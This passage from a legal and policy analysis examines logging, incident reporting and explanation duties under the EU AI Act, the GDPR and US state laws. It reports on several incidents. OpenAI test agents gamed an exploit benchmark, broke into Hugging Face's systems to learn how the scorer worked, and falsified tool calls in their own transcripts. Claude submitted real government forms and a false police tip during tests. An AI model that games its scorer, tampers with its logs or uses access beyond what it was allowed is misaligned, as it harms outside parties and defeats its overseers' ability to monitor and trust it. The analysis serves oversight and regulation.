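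The same paper uses 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems to test software that looks for gaps in companies' compliance. The software identified gaps in log retention perfectly, because it only had to compare the stated period with six months. Across all types of gap, it scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed gaps and false alarms. The sample is small, but the result fits the experience with the specific logging rule for police databases. Driouich and colleagues also found that logging gaps mostly come from decisions made before deployment, such as the choice of log format, which supports regulating logs at the design stage.

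### Logs that exist but cannot be used

A system can log every event and still leave an investigator unable to reconstruct a decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days. But an internal audit found two problems that security testing had not revealed. Nobody could trace the logs of the agents' tool calls to individual cases, and the agents had been consulting an outdated policy, which led them to demand unnecessary checks from customers.

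The difficulty was that several agents contributed to each decision. One retrieved documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results. Guda and colleagues concluded that the log had to cover the messages between agents and an auditor should be able to reconstruct a decision from a single case number.

If the hiring software worked this way, each agent could have a complete log and the employer still could not assemble one applicant's record. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that such logs are inadequate. That argument ought to succeed, since a log that nobody can connect to an applicant is little use for finding risks to applicants. But the regulator would have to win the dispute, and a rule requiring a case number would have avoided it.

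Article 12 also does not specify whether a log must survive a crash. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how much this protection slows a system. A fast system keeps its newest entries in temporary memory and saves them later, so a crash can erase the record of an action that has already taken effect. A safer system saves each entry to permanent storage before the action proceeds. On one computer, the fast method handled about 27,000 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds, while the safer method handled about 240 with a delay of 16 milliseconds.

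The slower method is fast enough for hiring, because 240 entries a second would cover all 400 applications in under two seconds. A frontier developer that serves millions of users would need many such systems in parallel, though other designs may be faster than Beshane's prototype, which writes entries one at a time. A provider can save money by choosing the faster method without clearly breaking Article 12, but the entries it would lose in a crash are the ones an investigator would most want to read.

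The article also does not mention digital signatures or other protection against tampering. The Act's general cybersecurity requirement is mainly about outside attackers, but a provider accused of discrimination might have its own reasons to alter a log.

### Unfinished standards and later deadlines

The legislators expected technical standards to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The most relevant international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in AI systems and includes a model of the information a log should contain. European standards bodies have also been working on a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. Neither standard was ready in October 2026.

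Standards have an advantage for AI agents because committees can revise a list of events to log more easily than legislators can amend a statute. But they also take important decisions away from legislators, such as whether a hiring log must identify the recruiter, which affects applicants' chances of proving discrimination. If the standards remain late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications.

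Most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, citing late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

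artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates. The logging rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and toys.

Even then, many older systems will be exempt. Hiring software put on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. Private employers have no final deadline, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The police directive was stricter on this point because it set a final deadline in 2026 for even the oldest databases.

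Providers could fairly complain about the Act as a whole that they could not build to standards that did not exist. That complaint is weaker for logging, because the six-month minimum for keeping logs has been in the text since 2024 and engineers know how to record a score, a time and a version number. Legislators postponed all the high-risk requirements together, so logging was delayed along with harder requirements such as accuracy and data quality.

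### The provider's duty and the provider's own check

Article 25 of the GDPR would bind the employer in the example, but the AI Act puts the main duty on the provider, who can change the software. Dewitte proposes a similar approach for privacy law. The deployer must still keep the logs it controls and monitor the system.

The provider must also show before sale that the system complies. It tests the system, prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. Snap's impact assessment required no tests, whereas Article 9 requires the provider to test against measures and thresholds it has defined beforehand. Those tests must ensure that the system meets all the high-risk requirements, including logging.

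But for hiring, the provider carries out the whole check itself. Under Annex VI, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own documentation, and confirms that its development process matches that documentation. The Dutch government's supplier ran Windows and compared its behaviour with the log, but Annex VI doesn't require an outsider to do this. Providers also check themselves for most other uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and exam marking.

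The exception is biometric systems, whose providers must bring in a notified body (an organisation authorised by a member state to assess products) if they have not fully applied a harmonised standard or common specification. An outside check is therefore most likely where the Act lists what the log must contain. Hiring software gets no outside check before sale, although its providers have far more freedom to decide what to record.

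The maximum fine is higher than under Article 25 of the GDPR. A provider whose system cannot log events risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to most other failures to meet the high-risk requirements. In Facebook's token case, Meta's fine for poor records was a tiny fraction of its fine for poor design. A shared maximum avoids that imbalance, although authorities will still decide the actual amounts.

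The Act also protects evidence after a serious incident. Once a provider has reported one, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule is worth copying for AI agents, because a developer will naturally want to fix a dangerous fault as fast as possible, and the fix may destroy the version that investigators need.

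### What frontier developers must document

The Act regulates AI models separately from the systems built with them. Its closest category to a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models.

Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

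1. evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

None of these is a duty to log what the model does in use. The third comes closest, because a developer can hardly "keep track of" incidents without any records, so the AI Office could argue that it implies adequate logs. But a developer could learn of incidents from customers' complaints or press reports. The legislators also explicitly required automatic recording of events in Article 12 but not in Article 55, so a court would probably hesitate to add it.

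The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these articles into more detailed commitments. It is voluntary, but developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing severe risks, sends the AI Office a report on each new model, and keeps records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years.

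The chapter is also fairly strict about reporting incidents. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and should cover the chain of events and, as far as known, the cause. But a developer without good logs could honestly report that it did not know the cause. The GDPR's duty to report data breaches has the same weakness.

The chapter's examples of how a developer might monitor a model after release include privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, and monitoring of reasoning traces that outsiders cannot see. These are examples, so a signatory may choose other methods. The chapter does not require anyone to keep such records, although it comes close to describing the ones an investigator would want.

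| | GDPR, Article 25 | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Controller | Provider of the system | Provider of the model |
| Automatic logs | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Minimum storage | None stated | Six months for logs, ten years for documentation | Ten years for documentation, under the voluntary code |
| Highest fine | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
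| Start | May 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

### Asking for records that may not exist

The Commission can require the developer of a frontier model to provide its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. It can also have experts evaluate the model, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But requests for information are useful only if the developer has kept good records.

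The Commission has begun to use them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

In the same month, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Logs would make some of those claims easier to verify, but even with better-equipped inspectors, the EU would still need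 a rule requiring developers to create those logs.

The July amendments added a narrower power, which applies when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office is now usually the only supervisor of such a system under the Act, and it can order the company to give access to the system, explain it, and keep all data needed to assess compliance.

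This power could stop a company from deleting logs during an investigation, but it applies only from the date of the order and only to data that relate to a duty in the Act. It would not have covered the agent in the PocketOS case, because one company made Cursor and another made the model. National authorities would supervise such a product, but they would have no logging duty to enforce for a programming tool.

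### A frontier model inside a high-risk system

The logging duty does apply once someone builds a frontier model into a high-risk product. Suppose the hiring software sends each application to a frontier model over the internet and receives a score and a short justification. The software company is the provider of the high-risk system and the model's developer is the company's supplier, so the software company must make the system capable of logging.

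An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. If its staff configure an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, they have probably changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, and under Article 25 of the AI Act the employer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A clause to that effect in the terms of use could leave a small employer responsible for logging in a product that it cannot redesign.

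The evidence in these arrangements is divided among several companies:

- The employer may hold the recruiters' decisions and the final list of candidates.
- The software company can record what it sent to the model and what came back.
- The model's developer may hold the exact version of the model, any hidden instructions and the full reasoning trace.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer of the hiring system to keep the logs under their control. They do not bind the model developer, which is neither. If the developer deletes the reasoning trace after a day, the provider has not broken the storage rule, because it never controlled the trace.

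Article 25(4) offers a partial remedy by requiring the software company and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the software company needs to comply. Since July 2026, the Act has also listed breaches of this duty as punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A contract could require the developer to keep traces for six months and hand them over on request. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, and a clause on logs would be an obvious addition. Without such a clause, a small software company will have to accept whatever the developer offers to all its customers.

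The software company has more control if it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because it can record the model version, the instructions and the reasoning trace on its own computers. This may be a reason for an employer that expects legal disputes to prefer an open-weight model even if it is slightly weaker.

### California and New York

The two main American state laws on frontier AI also rely on documents and incident reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

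These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but this duty does not cover records of what the model did. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

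The incidents that developers must report under SB 53 include a model deceiving its developer to evade control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer can report such behaviour only if it has noticed it, and a model that successfully evades monitoring may leave little to notice. Complete and protected logs would give investigators a chance to discover the deception later, but SB 53 does not require them.

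New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline helps the authorities respond but leaves developers less time to reconstruct what happened, so the first report will depend even more on existing records. Like SB 53, the act contains no general duty to log a model's or agent's actions.

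Singapore's 2026 guidance recommends the agent logs that these laws do not require, but it is not binding. In the EU, the AI Act's advisory forum discussed agents in November 2026 as a possible subject for future advice. The Commission must also report by 2 August 2028 on whether the list of high-risk uses needs new areas. Adding uses to the list would bring more agents under Article 12, but a general-purpose agent can delete a database while doing a task that no such list would include. To cover that case, legislators would have to base the logging duty on what an agent can do, such as access live data or run commands, instead of on the purpose it is sold for.

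## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what the records showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a law requiring logs "before deployment" might never have applied to it.

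OpenAI had detailed records of what the agents did. Outside investigators later used them to reconstruct most of the attack, but nobody at OpenAI read them in time to stop it.

### What the records established

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on two main sources. One is a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised in a software service they shared. The other is a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its raw reasoning trace. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators established that:

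- about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files;
- about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face;
- roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public;
- one agent coordinated much of the early work, and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

The reasoning traces also suggest why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Some ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in a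 forbidden way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for forbidden methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's technical report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. METR's account is more convincing because the traces match what the agents asked one another to do. Most of the coordinator's assignments were about making a cheat look legitimate. An investigator with only the commands would have seen agents searching for test data, and could reasonably have concluded that they wanted the answers.

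### Missing and false entries

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them from the first set. METR then substantially revised its report. An investigator who accepts a company's first selection may therefore misunderstand an incident even if the company cooperates.

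To check the larger set, METR took 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the set for the action that posted each one. It concluded that the agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's work, so the set covered only a little over 90% of the activity on the board. An inspector could use the same test wherever a company has two separate records of the same events.

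The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the action times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The EU's logging rule for police databases requires the log to record the date and time whenever an officer consults a record, and an AI law could easily require the same for every tool call.

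More seriously, agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' reasoning suggests that the false entries were meant to deceive the scorer, not human investigators.

OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. Neither document resolves the discrepancy, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

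The usual protections against tampering, such as chained fingerprints and digital signatures, would not have solved this problem, because they reveal later changes to an entry and these entries were false from the start. A better safeguard is a second record that the agent cannot reach, such as one kept by the company whose systems it contacts. Records of this kind helped identify the attacker. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

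Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, was misleading the investigators.

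A regulator that received complete logs would face the same choice between reading a tiny sample and trusting an AI system to read the rest. If it relied on an AI system, it would at least need to use one from a different developer and plant known faults in the logs to measure how many the system finds.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR could not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, or the quality of OpenAI's response. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the agents earlier.

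### Warnings before the attack

That account is fairly candid. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were leaving their test environments.

| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
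| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken control of the shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
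| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to the break-in on 20 July |

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days later, on 19 July, after an alert about an attack on its own network. It took another day to connect the problem with Hugging Face, although its first security alert had come two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had not attacked its network.

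Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, but its alerts were also too slow. The agents broke in on a Saturday. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has improved its alerting so that a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's transcripts contained clear warning signs. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. OpenAI already had software that scanned reasoning traces for such signs, but had mainly run it on employees' coding agents, not on research tests. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, so their success on these transcripts is weak evidence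 that they would catch a different kind of attack.

On 27 June, the alert reached people who understood where the activity came from, and they let the test continue, so better monitoring would not have been enough then either. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule addresses the June mistake more directly than any improvement to the logs. The proposal for frontier AI covers only the duty to keep records. A law would also need separate duties to monitor those records and to stop a system when the monitoring shows something dangerous.

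### Anthropic's search of its old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to run a search that found the first three of Claude's four break-ins during security tests. Neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed these three before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The transcript of the fourth was about seven months old when Anthropic found the break-in.

The first search missed the fourth case because Anthropic, which wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts. Anthropic reports that its later, much larger scan found all four break-ins again, which suggests that the scan can detect similar cases. The result is weaker evidence that it would detect misconduct that looks like ordinary web use.

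On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a number of such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic called the practical effects minimal and considered the behaviour much less serious than the four break-ins. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can learn little from the report about how long each case went unnoticed.

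Two of the cases have since become better known. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Claude was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. The model did the same thing again after three months, which suggests that nobody had noticed the first applications or that nobody had fixed the test.

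In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, so it probably did no harm. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Their complaint is reasonable, because a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic looked at the transcript.

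Anthropic and OpenAI had the evidence but did not look for it until something else prompted them, so these delays were not mainly a failure of record-keeping. Anthropic had kept hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a record of the January break-in was among them for months. The Finnish hospital, by contrast, could not identify who had read a nurse's file because it had never recorded the names.

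### An unreleased model under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face incident.

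Part of the uncertainty is about severity. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in at a software company does not clearly fall under any item on this list. If the agents obtain personal data, a regulator could argue that the incident breached data protection duties and therefore fundamental rights. That argument largely disappears if the agents use the same methods but find only test questions. The duty to report may therefore depend on what was stored on the victim's server, which the developer does not control or know beforehand.

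A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI made no formal report about another incident, in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission had published a template for such reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage companies to report doubtful cases.

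The other uncertainty is whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this puts such incidents outside the Act. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached the real world, but this exception seems to cover only trials that a company deliberately runs there.

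The Commission takes the broader view that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes models they never release. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release, because the Act is product legislation built around placing something on the market.

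The Commission's interpretation fits better with a duty to prevent loss of control, because a developer that waited until release to assess this risk could be too late. But the wording of the exemption gives developers a serious defence, which is strongest for a research model they never intend to sell and weakest for a model already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was. GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model both took part in the Hugging Face attack, so the Commission has an easier case than if the research model had acted alone.

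### The inquiries and California's lawsuit

The Commission has sent developers formal requests for information about their security, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models after release. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

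The AI Office can restrict a model or remove it from the market, but that would achieve little here. OpenAI had already shut down its research model by the end of July, and nobody outside the company could use it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin made a similar point to Soares, saying that a company can always answer that it has stopped using one model and moved to another. An order about how OpenAI runs and monitors its tests would be more useful.

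GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's frontier AI law. The state still sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's records of the alerts in June and early July could be important evidence for that claim. If so, other developers may conclude that careful records mainly help the people who sue them, unless the law penalises missing records at least as heavily.

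The US government has so far relied on instructions and voluntary guidance. According to Hoefer, a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a procedure. Federal agencies then published voluntary practices that cover incidents during training. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, for now, companies decide what, when and how to report.

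GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation after a report. METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI agreed. If it had refused, the public would have had no independent check on OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, and might not have learned that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

### When a duty to keep logs should begin

Article 25 of the GDPR applies from the moment a controller decides how to process personal data, whether or not it puts a product on the market. An EU company that trains a model on personal data must therefore comply during training, even if it never releases the model. This rule is a better starting point for an AI law than the AI Act's focus on products.

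A duty to assess a product before launch can come too late for frontier AI. In the privacy cases, a design fault usually does little damage until people start to use the product, so an assessor who finds it the day before launch is still in time. Instagram's public accounts could not expose children until children had accounts, and Snap's chatbot could not mishandle teenagers' messages until teenagers wrote to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, when neither Hugging Face nor anyone else was using them as a customer.

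A frontier model begins to pose a risk to outsiders when its developer first lets it run commands or contact other computers. A law could require developers to keep logs, and have someone monitor them, from that point. Storing the logs would add little burden, since OpenAI and Anthropic already kept most of the necessary records. Reading them quickly would be the greater burden. Such a law would have covered OpenAI's training runs in May, when agents left their first notes for one another, two months before the attack.

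## Explanations: credit-scoring judgments and the stated reasoning of AI models

Complete logs would have shown investigators what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but METR also needed the agents' reasoning traces to work out why. The proposed explanation requirement for frontier AI depends on how far investigators can trust such traces.

In disputes over credit scores, European courts have already set a demanding standard for what counts as explaining an automated decision. A credit agency can meet this standard because the agency chose the scoring formula and can work out how it produced a particular score. The developer of a frontier model usually cannot work out how the model produced a particular answer.

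### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Articles 13 to 15 entitle that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". No article is called a right to explanation, and only recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision itself.

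Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argue in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that these provisions create only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguish between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. A lender can describe its scoring system before anyone applies, including the types of data it considers and what it uses the score for. It can explain how it weighted one applicant's data only after it has scored her. On their reading, the GDPR requires only the general description. Their best evidence is that an earlier draft included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, which the legislators seem to have deliberately left out of the final text.

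Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They propose a functional test, under which the information must let the person do something, such as contest the decision or judge whether she has a discrimination claim. A general description of a scoring system would often fail that test. They would leave the form of the explanation open, because a fixed rule might exclude complex models that a company could usefully explain in another way.

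They also accept that if the law demands something a technology cannot provide, nobody can lawfully use that technology until the technology or the law changes. This was a fairly remote worry for credit scoring, but it is the main difficulty for frontier models.

Other scholars doubted that such a right would help much even if it existed. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information gives people only the illusion of a remedy. They point out that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. An earlier article, *Slave to the Algorithm?*, argues that the explanations computer scientists have developed may not match the legal conception of an explanation.

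### SCHUFA: who has to explain a score

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

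If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would owe her none because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates a score. On 7 December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse almost every consumer whose score is too low.

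An employer that buys hiring software built on a frontier model knows as little about the model as the lender knew about SCHUFA's formula. The court's reasoning would shift the duty to explain towards the software company that supplies the score. The duty would extend less easily to the model's developer, because SCHUFA calculated its scores as a controller, whereas a developer that handles applications on a customer's instructions may be only a processor.

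### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company objected that the logic was a trade secret.

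According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that she could not understand her score from this information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more.

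When CK went back to court, it emerged that the company had rated her unable to afford €10 a month, although the information she had received showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account did not match the facts. It appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the account, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

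The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. That largely settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The court also said what an explanation requires:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.
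- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- A national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Under the last of these, the company might tell CK that she would have received the contract if she had lived at her current address two years longer. This is close to the idea in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A company can give such an explanation without revealing its formula, and the explanation is useful to someone who wants to contest the decision.

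The words "actually applied" matter most for AI because they mean that even a clear and believable explanation does not satisfy the law if it misdescribes what happened. The court added that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the real result and the one CK received.

The court ruled that a company must give any information it considers a trade secret to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An AI law could use the same procedure for reasoning traces, which some developers hide from their customers. But the regulator would need people who can interpret the traces, and the Vienna court had to appoint an expert even for a credit score.

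### The AI Act's two provisions

*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) describes two duties that the AI Act adds for high-risk systems. Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and must supply information that helps explain it. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human played a real part.

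Suppose the rejected applicant for the warehouse job asks for an explanation under Article 86. The employer could reply that it interviewed only the 20 applicants with the highest scores and that hers was too low. That reply would describe the software's role and the main element of the decision, but she still would not know why the software gave her a low score. To explain the score, the employer needs help from the provider, and Evans and colleagues consider it unclear what the provider has to supply. Verma and colleagues point out that the Act contains no specific rules or techniques for making systems explainable.

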